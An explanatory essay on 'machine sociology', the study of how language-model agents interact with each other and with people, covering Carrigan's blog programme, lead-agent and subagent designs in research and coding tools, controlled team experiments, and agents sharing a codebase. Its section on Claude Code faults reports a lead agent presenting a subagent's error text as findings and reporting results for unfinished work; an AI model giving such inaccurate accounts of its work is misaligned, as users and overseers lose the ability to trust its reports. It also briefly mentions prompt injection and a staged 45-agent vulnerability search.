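# Machine sociology: how language-model agents interact with each other and with people in real deployments

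## What machine sociology studies and the terms it needs

Machine sociology is the study of how AI agents built on language models behave toward each other and toward people in real deployments. The name is recent and few people use it, but the subject is growing quickly because companies now sell software in which one agent assigns work to others, and agents that serve different people have begun to interact on the same servers and websites.

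The sociologist Mark Carrigan's January 2026 blog post, *Why we need a machine sociology #1*, starts with a small episode. Claude Cowork, an Anthropic product that carries out tasks on a user's computer, gave a piece of work to a second agent, then gave up on that agent and did the work itself. Carrigan describes Cowork as "frustrated", which is a guess at a feeling; only the failed delegation and the takeover were visible. Testing a single model would not show what the first agent told the second, how it judged what came back, or whether the user learned that the work had changed hands. The episode is only an existence proof, meaning that it shows something can happen but not how often.

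### The parts of one working loop

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can act as well as answer. The journalist Kelsey Piper (2026), in *Moltbook shows we won't pull the plug*, gives the example of a summer vacation in Puerto Rico. A chatbot answers questions about the trip, while an agent booking it checks the user's calendar, then the user's wife's calendar, then the weather, and so on. Each step is one turn of the loop. The model writes a request for an action, the software around the model carries it out and returns the result as text, and the model uses that text to write its next request.

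That surrounding software is called the scaffold. It gives the model its tools, memory, instructions and a turn to act, and two agents built on the same model can behave quite differently because their scaffolds differ. Some writers define an agent more strictly. *Beyond Static Responses* (2025), a paper on using such systems for social science research, places "LLM-based agents" at the third level of a scale, where they are expected to have long-term memory and coordinate strategically. Defining an agent as a model that uses tools in a loop is less strict and includes agents with no lasting memory.

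A model by itself keeps nothing from one session to the next. It can work directly only with the text in its context window, which includes the instructions, the exchange so far, and the results of its actions. A long job overflows the window, so many scaffolds keep a memory file of notes that the agent writes and the scaffold shows it again in later sessions. These notes are often summaries of earlier notes. The model Claude Opus 4.5 wrote, in a text republished in *A call for experiments in LLM villages* (Carrigan, 2026), "I don't remember yesterday — I read what yesterday's version of me wrote." A mistake in the notes can therefore pass into later work as fact. *When LLMs help each other* (Carrigan, 2025) describes an agent's memory log that credited the "team" with suggesting a change of approach that the agent alone had suggested.

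If the vacation job grows, a lead agent, which engineers also call an orchestrator, divides the task, assigns the parts and combines the results. It starts a subagent for each part, usually with its own context window. The separate window lets a subagent compare two hundred flights without filling the lead agent's window with fares. It can also lead to mistakes, because the subagent knows only what the lead agent passed on. If the instruction left out that the wife cannot travel before the tenth of July, the subagent may pick a cheap flight on the third.

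Peer agents work alongside each other with no built-in chain of command. A swarm is a large group of agents that run at once and can affect each other's work. An agent's owner is the person or organisation it should be acting for. In the vacation example, the owner is the user. The wife is not an owner, although the agent reads her calendar. If the hotel also answers through an agent, the hotel is that agent's owner.

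### A programme in blog posts

Carrigan trained in philosophy and sociology, according to *About Me*, and is a senior lecturer in education at the University of Manchester. He was using the phrase "machine sociology" by October 2025, but warned that it would be an exaggeration to treat the agents he had been watching as an experimental basis for such a sociology. He developed the phrase into a proposal in a series of posts that began in January 2026.

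Its core is a list of levels of relation. Intra-model relations hold inside one model's system, as between Cowork and the subagent it started. Carrigan divides inter-model relations into molecular and molar, words that social theorists use for the fine-grained and the aggregate. He does not define them further. A natural reading is that a few agents exchanging messages are molecular, and that a population of thousands, in which habits spread that nobody can trace to one conversation, is molar. Each level has a counterpart that includes people: the user whose task went to a subagent, the colleagues whose agents deal with one another, and the public affected by what the population does. Carrigan adds that the picture gets more complicated if a user and a model together count as one unit, but he does not work out how.

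The list is useful, but the word "model" fits it poorly. A lead agent may run on one model and its subagents on a cheaper one. Their interaction is then literally between models, but in every way that matters it is within one system. It is better to treat the system as the unit. People also take part in roles other than user. *The rapid rise of social gatherings conceived and enacted by LLMs* (Carrigan, April 2026) describes events that agents had conceived and organised for humans to attend. Carrigan called them novelty projects for the moment and expected serious commercial ones to follow.

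*Do large language models have a psychology?* (Carrigan, May 2026) distinguished machine sociology from two neighbouring fields. Machine psychology would study models in isolation, machine sociology would study their interaction with other models and with humans in particular situations, and machine anthropology would study the cultural forms that build up from that interaction over time. Machine psychology has the longest record under its own name. *Machine Psychology* (Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2023) proposed studying language models through behavioural experiments. Another large literature uses agents as stand-ins for human subjects. *Artificially intelligent agents in the social and behavioral sciences* (Holme and Tsvetkova, 2025) charts the ways AI enters social research, and simulations in which agents mimic a social situation are among the standard ones. Those simulations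 raise the concern that agents may not resemble people closely enough, but machine sociology does not need that resemblance because it studies the agents themselves.

This is a programme set out in blog posts, not an established discipline, and Carrigan ended the May post by saying he was not sure he stood by any of it. He has also prompted language models to criticise the idea on his blog. *Claude’s Roundup of Mark’s February Blogging* (Claude, 2026) calls the conceptual apparatus "promissory" and asks what a sociological perspective adds that computer science does not already provide. *What Should Mark Do in March?* (Claude and GPT, 2026), a dialogue from the following month, finds no settled answer to what the field studies, which methods are its own, or what would count as evidence against its claims. Because Carrigan prompted these criticisms himself, they carry no independent weight,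 but the questions are fair. The most promising answer to what sociology adds is the testable claim that how a group of agents is arranged changes what the group achieves, even when the models in it stay the same.

### Older versions of the question

*Why not a Sociology of Machines?* (1985), by Steve Woolgar, dates from the years of expert systems, programs that encoded a specialist's rules. Woolgar surveyed current writing about AI and found that it relied on a few convenient dichotomies and on very elastic notions of intelligence and expertise. He suggested that sociologists might use AI to re-examine their own central axiom, that there is something distinctively "social" about human behaviour. His question was more about sociology than about machines, and it didn't require observing how machines interact with one another, which they rarely did at the time.

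In the same decade, the anthropologist Lucy Suchman watched people struggle with a photocopier that had a built-in help system. She argued that people draw on plans as they respond to circumstances, but that plans do not determine what they do. Applied to agents, her argument is a reason not to infer a system's behaviour from its instructions. Other sociologists doubted that machines could ever be social. In a 1991 article, Alan Wolfe contrasted human beings, who interpret ambiguous situations, with machines assembled from parts that are "as dumb as possible". In Germany, from the late 1990s, a research programme called socionics brought sociologists together with builders of multi-agent systems to find out whether theories of society could help in designing software made of many interacting programs.

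*Machine Behaviour* (2019), by Iyad Rahwan and colleagues, proposed studying machines empirically, roughly as ethologists study animals, in the environments where they act. Carrigan describes the paper's approach in his notes on it, *The birth of machinology*. The approach has three levels of analysis (single machines, collectives of machines, and machines embedded among people) and relies on randomised experiments, observational inference and population statistics. He complains that this leaves no room for interpreting either the machines or what people make of them. His complaint applies more strongly to language-model agents than to the credit-scoring and trading algorithms the paper focused on, because these agents affect each other through sentences, and someone has to interpret what a sentence did in the exchange.

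*Human-machine social systems* (Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues, 2024), published in a journal that year under the title *A new sociology of humans and machines*, treats humans and machines as members of a single social system whose collective outcomes cannot be deduced from either kind alone. It argues that mixed groups differ from human ones because machines act differently from people, people treat machines differently from other people, and machines also interact with each other. Merely suspecting that machines are present can also change how people behave. The results it reviews are often counter-intuitive. Bots that acted with a little random noise, from central positions in a network, helped groups of people coordinate faster. Bots trained to behave like humans made mixed groups do worse than groups of only humans or only bots. Most of the machines in these studies are simple, with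 a narrow range of behaviours that a programmer or a reward signal fixed in advance. This line of work has its own research centre in Dublin, the Centre for the Sociology of Humans and Machines (SOHAM), while machine sociology in Carrigan's sense has none.

### Person and situation

*Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm* (Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that language-model agents already have a great deal of social knowledge before they interact. Until recently, the main framework for studying how artificial agents learn from each other was multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which programs begin more or less blank and adjust their internal weights as they receive rewards. A language model's weights stay fixed while it interacts, so it adapts only to the text in its context.

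The proposal borrows from an old dispute in psychology over whether stable traits or circumstances explain what people do. The "person", for an agent, is what training put into the model. The "situation" is the prompt, the other agents and the history of the exchange. An interactionist holds that collective behaviour comes from the two together and that neither predicts it alone. Ferrarotti and colleagues also write the idea as a recursion. At each step agent i gets an observation eᵢ of its surroundings and social information dᵢ from the other agents, and a function fᵢ turns the pair into a new internal state:

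hᵢ(t+1) = fᵢ(eᵢ(t+1), dᵢ(t+1))

The social information comes in turn from an exchange function φ, which takes in the states of all n agents at the step before:

(d₁(t+1), …, dₙ(t+1)) = φₜ(h₁(t), …, hₙ(t))

So every agent is both a source and a receiver. The effect of training is in f, while φ describes who can message whom and who sees whose work. An experimenter can hold either one fixed while changing the other. The first equation has no separate term for the agent's own earlier state. This is nearly right for a language model, which has to reread as text whatever it carries over from an earlier session. This is also why memory files matter so much. A habit that an agent picks up from a group may vanish when the context ends, unless somebody's notes carry it into the next one.

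The proposal supplements this core with methods for tracing cause and effect, measures from information theory, and a "sociology of machines" that builds on human social theory, on the assumption that this theory will not be sufficient. The proposal emphasizes interactions between machines, whereas Carrigan includes people at every level.

Ferrarotti and colleagues answer several objections. La Malfa and colleagues (2025) had argued that language models have no native social behaviour, and that researchers should remedy this by training them in multi-agent settings with established methods instead of inventing a new framework. Ferrarotti and colleagues reply that however the agents are trained, someone still has to find out how groups of them behave. That is true, but today's findings may not hold for agents trained differently. Another objection is that models trained on similar data to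 please similar raters will all behave alike, so studying them in groups adds little. Ferrarotti and colleagues reply that identical agents can still end up behaving differently, depending on how the group starts and who talks to whom. Experiments with groups of agents have begun to test this.

### Planned and unplanned interaction

Interaction is planned when a designer set up the contact for a purpose. In Carrigan's example, a coding agent such as Claude Code creates and organises subagents for specific tasks. Interaction is unplanned when agents, or an agent and an outsider, come into contact without anyone having designed it. Carrigan expects rapid rollout to cause much of the unplanned interaction, above all in dysfunctional organisations that are short of resources. His earlier post, *Why we need a machine sociology #2* (Carrigan, 2026), describes agents "bumping into each other" as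 they do their separate jobs.

Whether an interaction is planned depends on whether someone intended the contact, so a planned interaction can still go badly. Somebody planned the delegation in the Cowork episode, and it failed. Agents can also use a planned channel in unplanned ways. For example, a designer may open a group chat so that agents can report progress, and the agents may use it to copy one another. The distinction matters to researchers because it affects who can see what happened. A planned interaction usually has one operator, who can test it beforehand and holds all the records. When two agents with different owners collide on a server, each owner may hold only half of the records, and nobody may have had a chance to test the interaction.

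### What observation, tests and logs can establish

A field observation is a report of what agents did in real use. It can show that a behavior occurs outside an experiment, but it seldom shows how often, because people write up striking episodes without counting the dull ones. The observer may also influence the events. *Why we need a machine sociology #5* describes how Carrigan told an agent in the AI Village, a long-running group of agents with open-ended goals, that he hoped to build a similar village in Manchester. The agents then took up "village propagation" as a theme and began to deliberate about future villages. Carrigan called this "sociological prompt injection", after the trick of slipping instructions to a model inside other text.

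In a staged test, the researcher builds the situation and varies one thing to identify causes. The AI Village's organisers noticed that agents in a game-playing contest announced which games they were beating, and that other agents chose the same games and scored higher as a result. Carrigan's *Why we need a machine sociology #4* quotes the organisers' report that they ran the contest again without the group chat, and that the agents then stuck with whatever game they had landed on first. This directly supports the claim that how agents are arranged matters when the models stay the same, though the evidence comes from one task and one set of agents.

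Such tests are harder to design when agents interact. If a researcher gives agent A a new instruction and keeps agent B as the comparison, B still reads A's messages, so the instruction can affect B too. Statisticians call this interference. Researchers usually avoid it by comparing whole groups, which takes many more agents. Also, an agent that copies its neighbour in 40 of 100 staged contests may do so at a very different rate in deployment, because the rate depends on the conditions.

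Log reconstruction works backwards from recorded messages, commands and timestamps. It is best at establishing who did what, when, and after reading what. It can also test suspicions that come from observation, as it did on Moltbook, a social network for agents. Carrigan suspected from reading the site that humans were producing a substantial portion of the posts through heavy prompting. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, checked this using the timing of posts. The software behind many of the agents wakes them on a regular cycle, so an agent left to itself posts at regular intervals, and a human prompt breaks the rhythm. Li concluded that the posts that had gone viral, about machine consciousness and hostility to humanity, were overwhelmingly the work of people. However, a regular rhythm shows only that nobody was prompting the agent at that moment, and its owner may still have shaped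 the posts through instructions written earlier.

Logs are weakest as evidence of why agents act. Agents readily explain themselves, in their working notes or when asked, but the explanations may not give the real reasons. When ChatGPT gave Carrigan a fluent account of why it had answered one of his posts with a diagram, he labelled it "presumably post-hoc rationalisation". Ferrarotti and colleagues point out that a researcher can replay an interaction between agents with something altered, which is a better check than asking and isn't possible with human groups. If the log suggests that agent B changed course because of a message from agent A, the researcher can restore the exchange to the moment before the message, remove it, and run the exchange forward several times. Repeated runs are needed because the same model can respond differently to the same text.

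## A lead agent and its subagents in coding and research tools

In the simplest planned interaction between agents, a lead agent delegates work to its subagents. In March 2026, Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI tools, listed documentation for subagents in seven coding products and called the pattern widely supported. AI research tools also use it.

### One task from question to answer

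Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes the software behind Claude's Research feature. In one test, Anthropic asked for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. A single agent failed after slow searches done one at a time, but a lead agent that split the job among subagents found the correct answers. The steps below follow that job, with invented details where Anthropic gives none.

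The lead agent first reads the question, plans an approach and saves the plan to memory. The system truncates a context window that passes 200,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), which could delete the plan if it were not saved. The lead agent doesn't know what the user meant but did not write, such as whether a director who resigned last week still counts, so it makes its own choice. Only the user could notice a wrong choice, and only by reading the plan.

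Next, the lead agent writes a brief for each subagent. Anthropic found that a brief needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. Early versions let the lead agent write short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent then explored the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. More information is probably lost at this step than at any other, because the brief reduces everything in the lead agent's context window to a few sentences. The subagent can't easily tell that something is missing, because an incomplete brief looks complete. The lead agent has a better chance of noticing when the results overlap or leave gaps.

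The subagents then search in parallel, judging each result and refining the next query. In the 2025 system the lead agent waited for the whole batch to finish, so it could not redirect a subagent halfway, and the subagents could not coordinate with each other. If one found that a company had left the index, the others carried on as before. Users complained that agents were "not finding obvious information", and Anthropic's engineers could not tell why until they added full tracing of what the agents did. Human testers also found that the agents tended to choose content farms (sites written to rank well in search engines) over lower-ranked academic papers and personal blogs.

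Each subagent returns a condensed version of its findings, which tends to leave out dead ends and doubts. For example, a company whose website would not load may be missing from the list a subagent returns. The lead agent can notice the omission if it kept the full list of companies, but it cannot spot a wrong name without searching again. Anthropic compares this relaying to a "game of telephone" and recommends that subagents save their work as files and give the lead agent a reference to them, so that the original remains available.

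Finally, the lead agent combines the summaries and starts more subagents if it decides it needs more research. Once it has enough, a separate citation agent matches claims in the report to the source documents. The user can then follow the citations to the pages the subagents read, rather than rely on the subagents' summaries.

### What the gain cost

On Anthropic's internal research evaluation, a Claude Opus 4 lead agent with subagents running the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. This was a staged test by the company that sells the product, and Anthropic does not give the scores behind the percentage.

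The team also used far more tokens. In Anthropic's data, an agent typically uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many as one agent. Anthropic also analysed performance on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, and found that token use alone explained 80% of the variance. It concluded that multi-agent systems work mainly because they help use enough tokens to solve the problem.

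So the 90.2% does not isolate the effect of having a team. *When Does LLM Orchestration Pay Off?* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of comparison. A natural-execution design lets each system use as much computation as it normally would, to test whether the accuracy justifies the cost. A budget-matched design gives every system the same amount of computation, to test which one uses it best. Anthropic's result is much closer to natural execution. Customers need that kind of comparison, but testing whether organisation itself matters requires matched budgets.

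A lead agent can also start too many subagents. Anthropic's early versions started as many as 50 for simple queries. The engineers then wrote rules of thumb into the prompt: one agent with 3 to 10 tool calls for simple fact-finding, 2 to 4 subagents with 10 to 15 calls each for a direct comparison, and more than 10 subagents for complex research. Running work in parallel cut the time for complex queries by up to 90%. Anthropic doubted that the design would work as well for programming as for research, because most coding tasks have fewer parts that can run in parallel.

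### How coding tools arranged it in 2026

Coding products have adopted subagents, mostly for looking things up. Anthropic's Claude Code is the best documented. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, a new subagent sees neither the conversation nor the files the main agent has read. It receives a task message written by the main agent, its own standing instructions, a snapshot of the code repository's state, and the project's instruction files, where a team keeps its rules for the code. Two built-in subagents, for exploring and planning, don't get the snapshot or the instruction files, which saves time and money. A rule such as "ignore the vendor folder" therefore reaches them only if the task message includes it. Users can also leave the instruction files out for subagents they define themselves.

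A subagent has no tool for asking the user a question. If the brief leaves something unspecified, the subagent can guess, mention the gap in its result or, in newer versions and under some conditions, message the main agent. Users who want to avoid the problem can start a fork, a subagent that inherits the entire conversation.

Anthropic tells developers that only a subagent's final message returns to its parent. Subagents can start their own subagents, up to five levels deep, so a fact found at the lowest level may pass through five summaries before it reaches the main conversation.

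Anthropic has fixed some faults in Claude Code that could mislead a lead agent about its subagents' work. When a server error ended a subagent's run, Claude Code used to return the error text as the subagent's findings. A subagent whose tool list contained only misspelled names would start with no tools, and could return an empty or confusing result. The lead agent also sometimes reported results for a background subagent that had not finished. In each case, the lead agent lacked a reliable signal of whether the work had been done. These are field observations, without rates.

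OpenAI's Codex starts subagents only when the user explicitly asks, according to OpenAI's *Subagents*, whereas Claude Code delegates on its own when a task matches a subagent's description. By default, Codex keeps at most six agent threads open and does not let subagents start others. A companion page from OpenAI recommends starting with GPT-5.5 and using parallel agents for reading, testing and summarising. It advises more care when several agents write code at once, because their edits can conflict. *The Responses API Multi-Agent Beta* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a newer arrangement in which the model starts a tree of subagents on OpenAI's servers, instead of leaving the user's machine to start them and collect the results.

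Both companies' basic designs limit communication between subagents. Anthropic also has an experimental design, off by default, in which agents share a task list, claim work and message each other directly. For larger jobs, Anthropic offers scripts that run many subagents and cross-check their results.

### The shared-context objection

Walden Yan's *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (2025) argues against building multi-agent systems at all. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, published it the day before Anthropic published its account of the research system. In its example, a lead agent has to copy Flappy Bird, a simple phone game, and gives one subagent the moving background and another the bird. The first subagent makes a background that looks like Super Mario Bros., the second makes a bird that moves nothing like the one in the game, and the lead agent has to combine the two mismatched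 pieces.

Yan argues that agents should share their full working records. Copying the user's original request into every brief is not enough, because in a real product the meaning of a request depends on a long conversation and on what the lead agent learned while deciding how to split the job. Even with shared records, two subagents working at the same time cannot see each other's choices, and may draw the bird and the background in different styles. Yan's broader point is that every action involves unwritten decisions, which produce bad results when they conflict. Yan concluded that the default should be one agent working through the job in order, with a second model to compress the history if it grows too long.

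Yan's argument is persuasive for work whose pieces must fit together, but weaker as a general case against teams of agents. A single agent on a long job also loses information when its history is compressed into a summary, and Yan admits that compression is hard to get right. The evidence was also limited to an invented example and Cognition's experience with its own product.

Ten months later, Yan (2026) narrowed the claim in *Multi-Agents*, reporting that Cognition now runs multi-agent systems that work as long as only one agent writes while the others advise or review. In his judgment, swarms of agents that write in parallel still see little adoption. The same conflicts become harder to avoid when many long-lived agents share one codebase.

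One of Cognition's arrangements pairs Devin with a separate reviewing agent. The reviewer finds an average of two bugs in each code change Devin proposes, and about 58% of these bugs are severe, such as logic errors and security holes. Cognition got the best results when the two agents shared no context beforehand. Yan argues that the reviewer then has to reason backwards from the code, so it can question an instruction that Devin simply followed. The reviewer also works with a short context, which helps because models make worse decisions as their context grows, an effect known as context rot. Yan gives no false-alarm rate, so it is hard to tell how much of the reviewer's output is useful. Still, the finding qualifies his earlier principle. Agents that must produce matching parts need shared context, but an agent checking another's work may do better without it.

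Cognition has also built a manager version of Devin that splits larger jobs among child agents. Briefs were again a problem during development. Managers gave overly prescriptive instructions about code they did not know well, and they wrongly assumed that the children shared their state. By default, children did not pass on discoveries that their siblings needed to know about. Yan attributes this last failure to models not having been trained in settings where such messages were necessary.

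### Five team designs on the same budget

The best test of these claims so far is a controlled experiment. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The prompts, tools and total computation were kept the same, so the members of a team had to share the computation that a single agent could use alone. The revised paper covers 260 combinations of model, design and task set.

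The designs differ in who can send messages to whom. Averaged over all the tasks, they performed as follows:

| Design | Who exchanges messages | Tasks solved | Turns per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | Nobody | 46.6% | 7.2 |
| Independent | Subagents report to an aggregator that joins their outputs without comparing them | 37.0% | 11.4 |
| Decentralized | All agents debate with each other | 47.7% | 26.1 |
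| Centralized | A lead agent and each subagent | 46.3% | 27.7 |
| Hybrid | A lead agent and each subagent, plus some messages between subagents | 45.2% | 44.3 |

On average, a team did about as well as a single agent but took many more turns. Results varied widely by task. On financial analysis, the centralized team raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%, a relative gain of 80.8%. One subagent could examine regulation and news, another the company's official filings, and another its operations, without waiting for each other. Every kind of team beat a single agent on these tasks. Even the independent subagents, which shared nothing, did 57% better.

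On planning tasks in Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by between 39% and 70%. A single agent could make a wall block in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the materials and crafting the block. The centralized team assigned one agent to the recipe and another to the inventory, although the recipe was quick to find and every agent could already see the inventory. Only the third agent, which did the crafting, had a necessary job.

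The other results fall in between. On a test of everyday office tasks, the best team gained 5.6%. On a test of repairing real software, a single agent solved 52.2% of tasks, the centralized team 50.6%, and the independent team 44.4%. Yan's objection would predict this order, since the subagents that share least did worst. But the software test used only 20 tasks for each combination, so any single score is uncertain by roughly 20 percentage points either way. The finance result is firmer evidence against the broad version of the objection, since agents can work well without shared context if their parts of the work don't have to match.

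Web research allows a rough comparison with Anthropic's system. On that task, the centralized team, the design closest to Anthropic's, gained only 0.2% over a single agent, while the debating team gained 9.2%. The tasks and models differ from Anthropic's, so the gains are not directly comparable, but they fit Anthropic's explanation that most of its gain came from using more tokens. Kim and colleagues also found that strong subagents mattered more than a strong lead agent, which is some evidence against Anthropic's choice of a larger model as lead and smaller ones as subagents.

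The comparison's small token budgets limit how well its results apply to long jobs. They averaged 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt, while Anthropic designed its system for jobs that can overflow a 200,000-token context window. A team's main advantage on long jobs is that no single window has to hold everything, and that advantage had little chance to appear with such small budgets.

Kim and colleagues say their most robust finding is saturation, meaning that adding agents stops helping once a single agent solves more than about 45% of the tasks. Their statistics support this less firmly than they suggest. The regression term that holds up under their strictest checks is the single agent's score alone, which mostly shows that tasks easy for one agent are easy for a team. The saturation claim depends on a different term, for how that score changes the effect of adding agents, and that term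 does not hold up. The 45% threshold is still a reasonable rule of thumb, since it matched the outcome in 15 of 16 cases on two of the task sets, software repair and command-line work. If it holds, the advantage of teams over single agents should shrink on any fixed task as models improve, and the models in the study date from 2025.

Newer work points in a similar direction. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave single agents and teams equal budgets of thinking tokens on questions that require several linked facts. The single agents matched or beat the teams across three model families. Their theoretical argument uses a standard result, the data processing inequality. Let X be the evidence that a subagent read, Y the summary it wrote, and Z the lead agent's answer. If the lead agent learns about X only through Y, then

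I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. The answer cannot contain more information about the evidence than the summary did, however clever the lead agent is. This is certainly true, but it concerns how much information arrives, and a model may use a long text badly. If context rot is severe enough, a lead agent with a good one-page summary will answer better than one with the whole pile in its window. Whether delegation helps on a given job depends on which of the two losses is larger, and that has to be measured.

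Adding agents also helps only up to a point. In Kim and colleagues' tests with one to nine agents, an older Google model did best with seven, and a stronger one gained little beyond five in the centralized design. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that on web development tasks, each agent used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight and more in larger teams. Token use doesn't measure quality, so this result doesn't show whether eight agents build the best website.

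### How errors spread, and what a check changes

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a job has five steps, that each depends on the one before, and that an agent gets each step right 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that all five steps succeed is

0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

About 23 jobs in 100 go wrong, even though each step looks reliable on its own. If the five parts were independent, as when five subagents each look up one company, one mistake would spoil one row of the answer and leave the other four usable.

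Now let the lead agent check each step before the next begins. Assume that it catches four errors in five, never rejects good work, and has a faulty step redone once, with the same 95% chance of success. A step then succeeds with probability

0.95 + (0.05 × 0.80 × 0.95) = 0.988

and all five succeed with probability 0.988⁵, or about 94%. A single check at the end that is equally sharp, followed by one complete rerun when it finds a fault, gives about 91%. It needs one check instead of five, but it repeats nearly one whole step per job on average, against a fifth of a step when the lead agent checks as it goes.

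The assumption that checking catches four errors in five is optimistic. Kim and colleagues found that teams whose members checked each other's work, through a lead agent or through debate, cut factual errors by an average of 22.7%. If each step's error rate fell by that much, the chance of finishing all five steps correctly would rise only from 77% to 82%.

The lead agent also catches some kinds of error better than others. In centralized teams, 8.3% of the work left out a fact or constraint that the agents had already established, compared with between 15.8% and 25.2% for single agents. Contradictions also became rarer. Arithmetic errors that built up through rounding and unit conversions fell less, from a little over 20% to 18.3%. Independent teams showed almost no improvement on any of these. In hybrid teams, agents misread messages, had conflicting assignments or got out of sync with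 each other in 12.4% of cases, compared with 1.8% in centralized teams.

In the same study, Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralized teams 4.4 times. These figures are estimates of the extra computing work that coordination failures cause, based on the tokens in the agents' records. They do not mean that an independent team gets 17 times as many answers wrong. Kim and colleagues put the failure rate of teams at only about 1.1 to 1.3 times that of single agents. The average success rates imply a ratio of about 1.18 for independent teams and almost exactly 1 for centralized ones.

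The illustration also assumes that the check and the work fail for unrelated reasons, but the reasons are often related. A lead agent that misunderstood the user writes a mistaken brief, gets back work that fits the brief, and approves it. A reviewer with a clean context, like Cognition's, avoids part of this problem. So does checking something other than the subagent's summary, for example by running the program or opening the source.

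### What the user sees

Coding tools let users see much of what subagents do. Claude Code shows the whole tree of subagents in a panel, where the user can open a subagent's transcript, send it a message or stop it. The transcripts stay on disk for 30 days by default. When a background subagent needs permission for an action, Claude Code shows that subagent's name in the request. A message from another agent never counts as the user's approval. Codex also lets users switch between agent threads and labels each approval request with the thread it came from.

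Users don't see most of this unless they look for it. The main conversation contains the lead agent's combined answer, which may not show which subagent supplied which claim, or that a subagent failed and the lead agent did the work itself, as in Carrigan's Cowork episode. Reading six transcripts to find out would use up much of the time that delegation saved. A user can choose a particular subagent by name, but Claude still writes the instructions, so the user doesn't control what they leave out.

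Anthropic's research system gives the user a finished report with citations. The citations let the user check claims in the report, but they do not reveal relevant sources that the subagents never opened. Anthropic's engineers monitor patterns in the agents' decisions and interactions but, to protect privacy, not the contents of individual conversations. If the lead agent's brief to a subagent leaves out the user's most important condition, therefore, no person may ever read that brief.

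## Many coding agents sharing one codebase

Peer agents that share a codebase for hours or weeks have a harder problem than short-lived subagents, because they all keep changing the same program. Human programmers have long had the same problem, and the tools they use to manage it also record how well a group works together.

### What a shared repository records

Programmers keep a project's files, and the history of every change to them, in a repository. To change something, an agent makes a branch, a parallel version that leaves the main one unaffected. The agent saves its work there as commits, which record what changed, when, and who changed it. It then opens a pull request, a proposal to merge the branch into the main version.

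Suppose two agents are building a game. One adds a sword to the inventory file and the other writes a magic system in a new file. Git, the program that tracks the changes, can merge their branches automatically. But if both agents rewrite the line that sets the player's starting health, merging the second branch causes a conflict that someone has to resolve before the merge can finish.

These records make cooperation measurable. Every pull request has an outcome, and Git can show who last changed each line of a file. A researcher can therefore count how much of a group's work reached the main version and how often agents worked in the same files, without relying on the agents' own accounts.

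A clean merge doesn't prove that the pieces work together, because Git compares text, not behaviour. In an example from *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026), one agent's function returns a list where another agent's code expects a different data structure, a dictionary. The edits merge without conflict, but the program fails. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (2026) uses hidden tests to catch such failures. Pull requests also record only the later part of the agents' work. *Before the Pull Request* (2026) cites a dataset of over 456,000 pull requests by five coding agents and argues that such data miss how agents claim and divide the work beforehand. For example, if two agents spend an hour on the same bug and one gives up, only one pull request appears.

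### Forty-five agents searching for flaws

Agents that only read a codebase can't break each other's work, so they can easily share a search. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes a staged test in which 45 agents looked for security vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine (a simulated computer), and all of them had the same prompt and access to a shared forum. The agents reviewed each other's findings, and a separate arbiter agent decided which ones were valid and new. For comparison, Anthropic ran independent agents, each assigned a section of code.

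Using the model Claude Mythos Preview, the coordinated group found 266 vulnerabilities in 27 million tokens, and the independent agents found 21 in 6.5 million. Per million tokens, that is

266 / 27 ≈ 9.9 for the group

21 / 6.5 ≈ 3.2 for the independent agents

The group looks three times as productive. However, Anthropic had told the independent agents to search the core directories of each project, while the group could look anywhere, and roughly half of the group's finds lay outside those directories. Counting only the half inside gives

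133 / 27 ≈ 4.9

The advantage shrinks from about 3 times to about 1.5 times. Chance could explain much of the remaining difference, because 21 finds are compatible with an underlying rate anywhere from about 2 to 4.9 per million tokens. Anthropic therefore calls the two methods comparable inside the core directories. This calculation slightly understates the group's rate there, since it still includes the tokens the group spent elsewhere.

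So a large part of the group's lead came from being free to choose where to look. The forum may also have helped. The agents built their own tools and came to specialise in particular kinds of flaw, and Anthropic predicts that groups working this way will eventually beat uncoordinated search. The test can't separate the forum's effect from the effect of that freedom. Doing so would require a third set of agents that could choose where to look but had no forum.

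Only 12 vulnerabilities turned up in both searches. Anthropic describes the methods as largely complementary, but the independent agents added only 9 vulnerabilities to the group's 266. The choice of model also made a large difference. A coordinated group running Claude Opus 4.8 found 41.

### A game built by up to eighty agents

In its second experiment, Anthropic gave the agents a job in which they depended on each other. Groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based open-world fantasy game that runs in a web browser. Each agent again had its own virtual machine and access to a forum, and this time the group also shared a repository. Anthropic tested five Claude models.

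The merge fraction is the share of pull requests that the group had merged by the end of the run. The code-sharing score measures how far an agent worked in files that others also wrote. If an agent wrote a share p of a file, other agents wrote 1 − p of it. The agent's score is the average of 1 − p over all files, with each file weighted by p:

score = Σ p(1 − p) / Σ p

An agent that wrote a quarter of each of four files scores 0.75. An agent that wrote all of one file and a tenth of another scores 0.09 / 1.1, or about 0.08. An agent that never touched a file anyone else worked on scores zero. Anthropic reported the median score in each group.

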